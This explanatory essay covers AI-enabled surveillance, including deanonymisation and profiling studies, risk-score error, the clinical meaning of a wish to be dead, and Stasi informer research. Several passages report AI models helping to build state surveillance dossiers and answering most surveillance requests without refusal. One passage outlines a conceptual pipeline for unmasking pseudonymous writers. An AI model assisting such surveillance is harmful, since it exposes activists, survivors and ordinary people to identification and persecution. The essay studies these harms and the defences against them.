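# AI surveillance and despair: how pervasive monitoring harms people, and proposals to limit it

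## How AI widens surveillance, and what a wish to be dead means

Surveillance is the systematic collection and use of information about people in order to know, influence or control them. States have long practised it, and companies now do so routinely because phones, payment cards and websites record most of what their users do. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets organisations learn more from those records, mainly through machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The most extreme worry is that monitoring could become so complete and so hard to escape that people living under it would rather not be alive.

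The best-known warnings are about freedom. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a government with sufficiently powerful AI might compile a list of everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never voiced their disagreement. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), the journalist James Ball imagines US federal agencies matching posts about a protest against legally purchased bulk data to find out who wrote them. Some writers add that a permanent surveillance state would be a suffering risk, meaning a future with vast suffering, possibly worse than extinction. But the claim that losing freedom leads people to not want to live is a psychological one and needs separate evidence.

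Surveillance usually has four steps, whether a security service, an employer or a school is doing it. The organisation first collects records. It then links those that concern the same person, which together reveal what none reveals alone (aggregation). In Ball's example, someone who once used an X account to log in to a delivery service has tied an anonymous account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Third, the organisation derives facts the person never disclosed (inference) or estimates what the person is likely to do (behavioural prediction). Inference can work from very little data. Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, cites a 2018 system that estimated people's age, gender and smoking status from images of the eye alone. Finally, the organisation acts on the person, with a search, a stopped payment, an interrogation or an offer of help.

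Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Chinese officials used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse social media data, rate how politically sensitive the posts were and pick out people for what the officials termed "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of someone's movements and communications. Harm can begin well before anyone acts on the data, since people who know that someone is collecting it may hold back from lawful speech, reading or association (a chilling effect). Detention, debt collection and dismissal follow only when someone acts on it.

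### The labour limit

This sequence used to be too expensive to apply to most people. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about police who had followed a car for 28 days with a GPS tracker, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Only an unusually important investigation could have justified the agents and vehicles needed to follow someone for that long.

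Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, compared the costs of different ways to track a person's location. Following a car covertly with five vehicles for 28 days would cost about $184,800, or $275 an hour, nearly all of it wages. A GPS tracker would cost $240, or 36 cents an hour, and the cheapest phone company's location service $30, or four cents an hour. They proposed that courts find a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy when a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one did, so that the law replaces the protection that high costs used to provide. They conceded that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. Their estimates also leave out the cost of reviewing the location data afterwards.

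In *AI and Mass Spying* (December 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance, in his narrow sense of the word, reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought, while a detective hired to spy reports what the person said. The internet had already made surveillance automatic and universal, and because companies store the data, a watcher can even find out where somebody was last year. Spying still required a human being to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier expected AI to remove that limit, since software that can summarise an hour-long meeting can also sort millions of conversations by topic, or find everyone who plans to attend a protest. He granted that such tools miss things and get others wrong, as people do, but unlike people, they can run in millions of copies.

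By 2026, Chinese intelligence work on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a platform that compiled dossiers from mobile phone data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the platform covered roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's operators and bypassed a rule requiring a court order before an operator could disclose certain records.

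Both cases come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own customers. Anthropic presents them as the most notable misuse it found, not as typical. They are good evidence of what the operators built but much weaker evidence of what happened to the people in the files. Neither Axios nor The Next Web reports anything further about those people.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He may be right about the categories of people, but Alito's reasoning suggests that he understates the effect on their number. An office that can finish thousands of investigations a month does not have to reserve them for its most important suspects. A supplier's refusal also does not reliably bring costs back up. After Anthropic banned the accounts,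 the Malian platform kept running on other models installed locally. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable help in response to 33 of 55 plain requests for surveillance assistance, such as designing infrastructure or writing monitoring code. Such requests are hard to refuse because they look like ordinary technical questions.

Democracies are adopting the same methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the campaign group Privacy International thinks it likely that British intelligence agencies use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets, though it can't be certain because the agencies disclose almost nothing. It suggests that the change may matter as much as the public's move onto an unencrypted internet in the 1990s.

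The conscience of the people doing the work also limited surveillance. Amodei points out that autocracies have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Software that selects the targets removes some of the points at which an official might have balked.

### How a risk score is learned, and how it goes wrong

Much of this sorting ends in a risk score, a number or category used to decide whom to check, stop or help. To build a scoring system, an organisation collects past cases, each with some facts about a person and a label, the outcome that an official recorded. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new person, the model then produces a figure that is roughly the share of past people with similar facts who had that label. Even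 the people who build a neural network usually cannot tell which patterns its output is based on, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) explains, and the person being scored knows less still.

The model's weak point is its training labels, which record what officials found or believed. It has no other access to the truth. In an invented example, a customs office covers two airports, each with 10,000 travellers, of whom 200 are smuggling something. Officers have always distrusted the first airport, so they searched half of its travellers and only a tenth of those at the second. If every search of a smuggler succeeds, they caught 100 people at the first airport and 20 at the second. The files list everyone else as clean. A model trained on these files will rate travellers at the first airport as five times as risky, although the true rates are identical. If the office then moves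 more officers there, they will catch more people, which will add to the apparent evidence for the difference when the next version of the model is trained.

Training only on travellers whom officers searched would remove this distortion, provided that the officers had picked them at random, which they seldom do. But it would not correct false labels. If clerks recorded honest mistakes on a form as smuggling, the model will learn to find people who make mistakes on forms.

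Three terms describe how well such a system performs. Suppose the office scores 10,000 travellers, of whom 200 are smugglers, and the system flags 500 people, 160 of whom are smugglers.

- Precision is the share of the flags that are correct: 160 of 500, or 32%.
- Recall is the share of all true cases that the system finds: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- A false positive is a person whom the system flags wrongly. Here there are 340.

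The office could truthfully advertise this system as 96% accurate, because it is also right about the 9,460 honest travellers it leaves alone, but that figure is of little use to the 340 it wrongly flags.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. If only 20 of the 10,000 travellers were smugglers, the same system, with the same recall and the same rate of flagging honest people, would find 16 of them and still flag about 346 innocent travellers. Its precision would drop from 32% to around 4%. Terrorist attacks and suicides are also rare, so precision in predicting them tends to be low. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more of the true cases but also produce more false positives. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fourth step of the chain, since a wrongly flagged person may be politely questioned or locked up.

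### The wish to be dead

"I would rather die than live like that" is usually a judgement about a way of life, and somebody can mean it sincerely without being suicidal. The clinical term "wish to be dead" is narrower. It is the first item in the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), an interview that clinicians and drug researchers use. A person meets the item by reporting thoughts about being dead or no longer alive, or a wish to fall asleep and not wake up, even if they have not thought of doing anything to bring this about.

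The US Food and Drug Administration's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), a draft guide to measurement in drug trials, classes the wish to be dead as passive ideation. It ranks four categories of active ideation above this, from general thoughts of ending one's life to a plan with some intent to carry it out. Behaviour forms a separate group, which includes attempts, defined as potentially self-injurious acts with at least some intent to die. Self-injury without any such intent has its own category.

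According to the FDA guide, earlier trials that looked at suicidal thinking without regard to severity found no evidence that it predicted suicidal behaviour over the short term, but two later analyses found that the severity of the thinking did. A wish to be dead is therefore a reason to ask further questions and offer help, but a poor basis for predicting that someone will act. It can also coexist with a wish to live. *Expanding the Measurement of Suicidal Desire* has people rate, on separate scales from 0 to 8, how much they want to live "right now" and how much they want to die.

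People under surveillance can suffer general distress, such as fear, shame, exhaustion and anger, without ever wishing to be dead. That distress is a harm in its own right. A survey that finds employees tense under monitoring is evidence only of tension. To support the claim that surveillance makes people wish to be dead, researchers would have to ask something close to the first Columbia item, both of people who are being watched and of comparable people who are not.

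### What different kinds of evidence can support

A similar problem arose with drugs that doctors suspected of causing suicidal thoughts. The suspicion often began with individual case reports, which the FDA guide treats as grounds for concern that should be tested with systematic data. The guide's evidence on antidepressants and epilepsy drugs came from pooled trials comparing patients on the drug with patients on a placebo.

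Evidence about surveillance can be ranked in a similar order by how well it shows that the watching caused the harm. Testimony ranks lowest. It can establish that something happened, and it conveys what the experience was like better than any other evidence, but it cannot show how common the experience is or what would have happened without the surveillance. Surveys show how common a feeling is. Yank-Jacobs cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data, and 61% doubted that anything they could do would make a difference. Such a poll cannot show whether surveillance caused the resignation or whether resigned people answer that way about most things.

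Official inquiries rank above surveys because they can compel witnesses to testify and organizations to hand over documents, and so can establish what a system did, to whom and when. But they rarely have a comparison group. Natural experiments have one because a border, a date or an administrative rule exposes some people to surveillance but not others who are otherwise very similar. In a controlled experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to be watched or not, which rules out most other explanations.

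Experiments are less useful for judging how bad the harm can get. No ethics committee would let researchers subject volunteers to years of informers or the threat of detention, so controlled experiments measure mild, brief surveillance, and the worst cases are recorded mainly in testimony and files. Even strong experimental evidence of small effects does not establish that large ones occur, and a harrowing account does not show that the same would happen to most people.

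Suicide is the hardest outcome to trace. It usually follows a combination of things, such as mental illness, loss, debt, isolation and physical pain, and the person can no longer say which mattered most. Relatives and coroners have to reconstruct the rest from incomplete records. Surveillance systems add to the difficulty because they often select people who are already in trouble, so a higher suicide rate among people a system has flagged might reflect the trouble, the flag or both. Even the best group data leave the causes of individual deaths uncertain. A trial can show that more patients had suicidal thoughts on a drug than on a placebo, but not which of those patients would have had them anyway. An inquiry may still reasonably conclude that a false accusation or a relentless demand for money contributed to a death, especially if the person left a record of it, but such evidence doesn't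 normally support a stronger conclusion.

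## Language models that identify anonymous writers, build profiles and predict behaviour

Someone who writes under a pseudonym usually reveals many true details, such as their city, job or hobbies. No single detail identifies the writer, and for most of the internet's history few people had the time to combine them. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of that work for a few dollars a person.

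### How ordinary facts single out one person

Information theory measures in bits how much a fact narrows a search, and each bit halves the number of possible matches. Singling out one person among 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, takes about 28 bits, since log₂(330,000,000) ≈ 28.3. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the population supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare facts narrow the search far more than common ones.

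Suppose a forum user has mentioned four things over the years. The shares here are invented but not unusual.

| Fact | Share of the population | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular mid-sized city | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 660,000 |
| Has a particular job | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 660 |
| Falls in a five-year age band | 1 in 15 | 3.9 | 44 |
| Has a fairly uncommon hobby | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.44 |

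The four facts add up to 29.5 bits, slightly more than the search requires. On average, 0.44 other people would match all four by coincidence, so there is about a 64% chance that the writer is the only person in the country who does. Adding the writer's sex raises that chance to about 80%.

The calculation treats the facts as independent, but they often aren't. People who work in film are more likely than most to live in Los Angeles, so learning both facts narrows the search by less than the sum of their bits. A false or outdated detail is a bigger problem, because it rules out the right person. The calculation also shows only that a unique match exists. Someone still has to find that person, and no directory lists Americans by hobby.

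Researchers first solved that search problem for data in tables. Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A ZIP code holds around 10,000 people, about 5,000 of each sex, and an 80-year span contains some 29,000 dates of birth, so there is an 84% chance that nobody else shares all three. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had released for a competition, to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of ratings per person. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of a person's place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

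These methods mostly could not use ordinary posts, which are not organized in columns. A remark about a long commute gives a clue to where someone lives, but until recently only a human reader could pick it up.

### Finding the author of anonymous posts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove that obstacle. Researchers can check an identification only if they already know who the writer is, and people who really want anonymity have not told anyone. The team therefore began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, account names and web addresses, and gave the description to a system that could search the web by itself. It correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named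 the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The system did worse when people had revealed less. It identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on careers in software. Many of the 36 had discussed general questions about the trade without mentioning an employer or a project. The system identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit but also named the wrong person five times.

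A harder test used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The team chose 33 in which the scientist had talked about past research, and judged that the system had identified nine of these scientists correctly and two wrongly. This test is closer to real life than the one on Hacker News because the scientists had not linked their interviews to their identities, but the team had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of them.

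Web search makes it hard to tell how much of the work the language model does, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matches profiles within a fixed set. It works in four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model condenses a person's posts into a summary of traits, interests and incidental disclosures.
- **Search.** The system converts every summary into a long list of numbers, such that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates.
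- **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted candidates in detail and selects one or none.
- **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold that gives the precision they want.

Researchers used a language model pipeline to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method achieved a recall of only 0.1%. The pipeline's extraction and search stages alone reached 4.4%, and adding its reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. Larger pools of candidates offer limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate that it would be 27% with 100 million.

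The system found very few people on another task. The team split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users in two, with posts from a large film forum on one side and posts from smaller film forums on the other. The system then had to rejoin the halves using only the films each person had discussed. Its recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. Almost half of the users had mentioned only one film on both sides, which gave too little information to identify most of them. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of those users but 48.1% of the users who had mentioned ten or more films on both sides. People therefore become easier to identify the more they post. When the team split 5,000 Reddit users' full histories by date, leaving a gap of a year, the system rejoined about a third of them at 99% precision.

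Lermen and colleagues concede that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than real pseudonymous ones, so they expect their recall figures to be too high. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to an account may never have cared about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that a person has deliberately kept apart. But the researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for real profiles, because a well-calibrated system will not guess when a profile is vague.

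That argument needs a further condition. In most of their tests, every person sought was somewhere among the candidates, whereas a real searcher often looks for someone who isn't there. If π is the share of people sought who have a match, T the share of those whom the system matches correctly, M the share of those whom it matches wrongly, and F the share of people without a match for whom it still offers a name, then

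precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

The team reports that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would find at least 9% of such people at 90% precision. This requires F, the rate of false matches among people who have no match, to be no more than about one in a million. The team measured F on 5,000 people, far too few to establish so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the test would probably show no errors, yet precision would fall to around 8%. The evidence is much stronger that the method works on a known group, such as the members of one forum or the staff of one company, than that it works when almost none of the people sought are present.

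Later work confirms the main result. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write an interview for each of 822 people who had identified themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The interviews used true details from each person's public pages but left out the name. The best of the 15 model set-ups tested identified 48% of the people. Two of the five strongest set-ups use models that anyone can download and run outside any supplier's control. Three downloadable models named between 15% and 28% of the people without web access, using only their training, so taking a page offline does not necessarily help.

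Wen and Li warn against treating these figures as an estimate for the whole population, since everyone in the test had a public trail. They also searched all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, which covers many occupations, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to the present risk for ordinary people, although it leaves out any correct matches they could not confirm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the system did not choose it, the system named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases.

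Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that language models with access to outside information sometimes linked records to named individuals during harmless tasks, without being asked to. In a rerun of the Netflix problem with the fewest known ratings per person, such systems identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

These experiments show what is possible, but they did not follow anyone whom a stranger had unmasked, so they don't measure the harm. Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers as people who depend on anonymity. People who use a pseudonym to discuss suicidal thoughts have similar reasons to stay anonymous, and some might stop writing if they expected to be identified. That would be a serious chilling effect, but these studies did not test for it.

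### Building a profile from a name

A stranger who already has a name can work in the other direction and collect information about the person. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what such a search exposes into three tiers, which it compares to an iceberg. The visible tip is information that directly identifies someone, such as an email address or a link to a personal page. The second tier is what a reader can infer from a single text. For example, a writer who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne. The deepest tier is what a reader can learn only by combining several pieces of information. In one of the paper's examples, a student posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out, and elsewhere mentions food near campus. The city shown beside the post points to one university, and the conference's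 public list of papers then gives the student's name.

Researchers built a system that starts from a full name and an employer or university and searches the public web in rounds, using what it finds to decide where to look next. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. With the most accurate underlying model, it collected about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct, for less than $3. Three doctoral students doing the same job by hand found about 15 facts per person, all correct, in 18 minutes.

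Chen and colleagues claim more than 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The run with the published price took about 21 minutes. Another model took only five and was 92% accurate, but it refused to work on 30% of the people. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones. A reader can't tell which they are, so an employer or a police officer could act on any of them.

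Computer scientists have unusually full public records, so the team repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The system found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It used the places and dates of one volunteer's posts about hobbies and restaurants, none of them sensitive by itself, to work out how the person travelled each week, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed the findings and was shocked. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said the material was beyond their control.

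Chen and colleagues also found this sense of powerlessness in 2,159 comments on a Chinese social media post. The post's author had discovered that a name and a region were enough to bring up university publicity articles with their photograph and course of study. "Helpless" was the most prominent sentiment, and some commenters described harassment and anxiety. The team used a language model to classify the comments and checked a tenth of them by hand. They acknowledge that a single post is not statistically representative. People who comment on an alarming post are also likely to be the alarmed ones. The comments show that some people feel this helplessness, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Helplessness is also far from a wish to be dead, which the researchers did not ask the commenters about.

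Unlike the commenters, the volunteers knew which pages had revealed their identities. Some used the reports to formally request erasure, and publishers removed the original pages and copies.

The system in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) turns a person's posts into a network of linked concepts, each of which points back to the post it came from. When it infers something about the person, it can list the posts it used as evidence. In one synthetic case, it inferred a low income from a few remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life, none of which stated an income.

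On real Reddit histories, the system guessed age and sex correctly about 85% of the time, though random guessing would get sex right about half the time. It cited a median of only about 3% of a person's posts for each inference. For 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, the team deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. Deleting a few revealing posts therefore helps more than deleting posts at random, but the system still gets most inferences right because the same facts appear in many ways across a long history.

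### Predicting what a person will do

A detailed profile of a person is not a reliable basis for predicting what they will do next. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best entries explained roughly a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship and about a twentieth of the variation in the other outcomes. Their predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

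Some outcomes are easier to predict. In 2023, Savcisens, Lehmann and colleagues described life2vec, a model they had trained on Danish registers of health, work and income covering about six million people. It was better than existing methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within about four years. But few people of that age die within four years, so, as in the customs example, even a fairly accurate system would be wrong about most of the people it predicted would die.

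Since 2025 much of the effort has gone into "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built twins from interviews. Because people do not answer a survey the same way twice, Park's team divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again. On a general survey of social attitudes, twins built from interviews scored 0.83, and 0.86 when they also had the person's survey answers. On economic games, where people make choices instead of reporting opinions, the twins scored only 0.66.

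Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the same attitude survey, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing what kind of person someone is. A whole interview adds about nine points. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each participant, predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, or about 88% of the accuracy that people's own consistency would allow. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a way of selecting the relevant parts of a person's history, which raised the share of exactly correct answers from 56–57% to 62–63%.

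*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models were tested on estimating personality from a person's writing, many had a low average error simply because they guessed close to the population average. Such a model looks accurate across a large group but is most wrong about the people who differ most from the average, and in surveillance those are often the people under scrutiny. A watcher who mistakes a prediction about a type of person for knowledge of one person will treat some individuals according to what others like them have done.

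On this evidence, current systems are good at recovering stable facts about a person, such as a name, city or occupation, and fairly good at guessing opinions. They are much weaker at forecasting events in one person's life, but a poor forecast can still harm that person if an agency acts on it.

### How well defences work

The usual way to protect people in published text is to mask names, dates and places. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this and several alternatives on 53 real interviews from the Anthropic collection that an earlier search had linked to particular people. They had three models try to identify the speakers again after each treatment, and measured how much of the content useful to a researcher survived.

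| Treatment of the text | Speakers identified, of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide a fixed list of attributes (an earlier method) | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| Rewriting adapted to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
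| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59% |

Differential privacy adds calibrated randomness to data to guarantee a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal. The strict version protected everyone, but only by making the text unusable. The adaptive method did best overall. It has a model with web access look for details that could identify the speaker, such as an unusual project, and then rewrites only the risky passages. However, it offers no guarantee. Li and colleagues caution that stronger models may find what these three missed; by then, a publisher cannot take back an interview that others have already copied.

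Wen and Li's results on their invented interviews are similar. After masking, at least one model could still identify the subject in 85.3% of a sample of 143 interviews that had been identifiable before masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy further, to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it during the search, so anyone who could read the search record would have the name too.

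Writers can also protect a post before publishing it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines careful rewriting with a short string of text, appended to the post, that makes a language model refuse to guess the writer's attributes. On several downloadable models, this cut correct guesses from around 50% to below 5%. Finding such a string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies do not give for their closed models. Only rewriting was possible on those models, and it cut correct guesses from 57–71% of attributes to 24–42%. Anyone who notices the appended string can also delete it, leaving only the protection from rewriting.

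Defences that rely on the profiling system to limit its own use worked worst. Chen and colleagues instructed four models to refuse privacy-invading work, but the models refused almost nothing, with a refusal rate of at most about 7% at any stage. Planting misleading text on a target's web page blocked at most 0.23% of attempts. The likely reason is again that profiling breaks down into ordinary-looking requests, such as summarising a page or ranking a list. For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect deanonymisation. They place somewhat more hope in the websites that hold the posts, which could limit bulk downloads and automated copying. Chen and colleagues add that universities and employers could publish less, for instance by using initials in award announcements and removing hidden location data from photographs. Neither team tested these measures,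 though they would act before the data spreads.

### Which inferences people accept

People often do not want to prevent inference, though defences of this kind assume that they do. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own past conversations. The participants rated 215 inferences in all, with an average comfort of about 4 out of 5. They were more curious than distressed, and one compared the result to a journal.

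Fourteen of the 18 nevertheless found at least one inference uncomfortable. Average comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people rated as both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman recoiled at the suggestion that she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it, but she had not expected her conversations to reveal it. Even among the accurate inferences, participants thought that about one in seven was something the system had no need to know. Others objected because the system had got them wrong, for instance by treating a single request as a lasting habit.

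Participants' comfort depended more on who would use the inference than on any other aspect of access they rated. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside services used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants felt they had made a deal with the AI company but not with advertisers or outside services.

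The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, and the conditions were gentle for profiling: participants had volunteered to see their own profiles in private and could skip anything. The commenters Chen and colleagues studied had discovered that strangers could look them up without their consent and that they couldn't prevent it, and they described helplessness rather than curiosity. The two groups differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the ratings may help explain why the same inference can be welcome in one setting and frightening in another. Inferences that leave the original service can reach people the user never chose to deal with, including government agencies that buy personal data from brokers.

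## East Germany's secret police and experiments on being watched

Experiments on deanonymisation and profiling end once a system has attached a name or a fact to someone. Most of what researchers know about the years that follow comes from East Germany, where the state kept using such knowledge against its own citizens. East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), was a one-party state from 1949 to 1990. After reunification, the German government opened the secret police's files to researchers and to the people described in them. The police had no machine learning, so people collected the information, drew the conclusions and did the harm, and the files record much of what they did.

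### A network of ordinary informers

In the 1980s the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together more than 1% of the population. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, describe the informers as ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose whom to recruit, generally turned volunteers away and rarely forced anyone, so many informers cooperated out of conviction or for some advantage at work. In 1988 East Berlin had one informer for every 165 inhabitants and the district of Cottbus had one for every 84, according to Kaufmann, Nussmann and colleagues (2025) in *The long arm of repression*.

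Most people knew that there were informers around them but not who they were. The dissident Jens Reich compared the Stasi's presence to a scratchy T-shirt. A report could deprive someone of a university place, a promotion or a job, and the regime often punished its critics' relatives too. Surveillance on this scale took one full-time employee for every 200 inhabitants. The need for so much labour protected most people elsewhere, but the East German government was willing to pay for it.

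### Zersetzung

In 1975 the GDR signed the Helsinki accords, in which governments on both sides of the Cold War promised to respect human rights. Open persecution now did more damage to its reputation abroad, and Kaufmann and colleagues write that the secret police had to find subtler methods. A Stasi directive of January 1976 called these methods *Zersetzung*, meaning disintegration or decomposition. It told officers to ruin a target's reputation with a mixture of true facts and plausible falsehoods, to arrange failures at work and in private life, and to spread suspicion within groups of friends or activists.

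The Stasi could target people on suspicion alone, even if they had broken no law. An application to leave the country could prompt that suspicion, according to Maltusch and Spitzer's German book chapter on the method. Informers, employers, teachers and the police all took part, tailoring the measures to each person and hiding their source, according to *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression*. The Stasi trained its officers in what it called "Operative Psychology" at an academy near Potsdam, as *Psychology and the fall of Communism* recounts.

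Zersetzung went well beyond watching, but it depended on surveillance, because an officer first had to learn what a person cared about and whom they trusted. The target lost a job or a friend and often could not tell whether the cause was the Stasi or bad luck. *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression* (Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) quotes one person who had applied to leave the GDR: "I was NEVER alone anymore". Wherever this person parked, there was always another car, and the children faced constant harassment at school. When the family took a trip to Berlin, Stasi officers pulled them into a car and questioned them one by one.

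Researchers class Zersetzung as soft repression, meaning measures by which a state intimidates or isolates people without imprisoning them or using physical violence.

### Comparing counties on either side of a border

Historians have long argued that the Stasi destroyed trust between East Germans, but a simple comparison of places with many and few informers cannot test the claim. The Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state, or to places with an active civic life to monitor. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting.

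Lichter and colleagues got around this by using differences between Stasi district offices. Berlin controlled almost everything in the GDR, and the districts had no power to make laws, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to cover its territory. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border therefore had the same laws but could have quite different levels of surveillance. The government had drawn those borders rather chaotically in 1952, and many of them cut through older provinces.

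The team paired neighbouring counties across these borders and compared people who had lived in them in 1989, using a household survey that followed its respondents until 2010 even if they moved. Active informers made up 0.38% of a county's population on average, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%.

Pairing leaves one problem. A county may have had more informers than its neighbour for local reasons, such as a restless factory. The team therefore added an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the number of informers but, by assumption, affects residents in no other way. Their instrument was the average informer density in the rest of the district, leaving out the county itself. If a one-unit rise in the instrument changes a county's density by γ and its residents' trust by ρ, the effect of density on trust is

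β = ρ / γ.

For trust in strangers, the two estimates were nearly equal (ρ = −0.094, β = −0.098), so a county's density must have moved almost one for one with that of the rest of its district.

The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 inhabitants than the average of 38.

| Outcome after reunification | Simple comparison of all counties | Border pairs with the instrument |
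|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.066 standard deviations higher | 0.098 lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.091 standard deviations lower | 0.261 lower |
| Intention to vote | 0.009 standard deviations lower | 0.109 lower (4.5 percentage points) |
| Time spent unemployed | 0.5 percentage points more | 1.4 points more |
| Monthly income | about 4% lower | about 5% lower (€84) |

Over 20 years, the extra unemployment comes to about three months per person. Lichter and colleagues compare the loss of income to the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling. They reach the same conclusions about trust, income and unemployment in their 2021 journal version.

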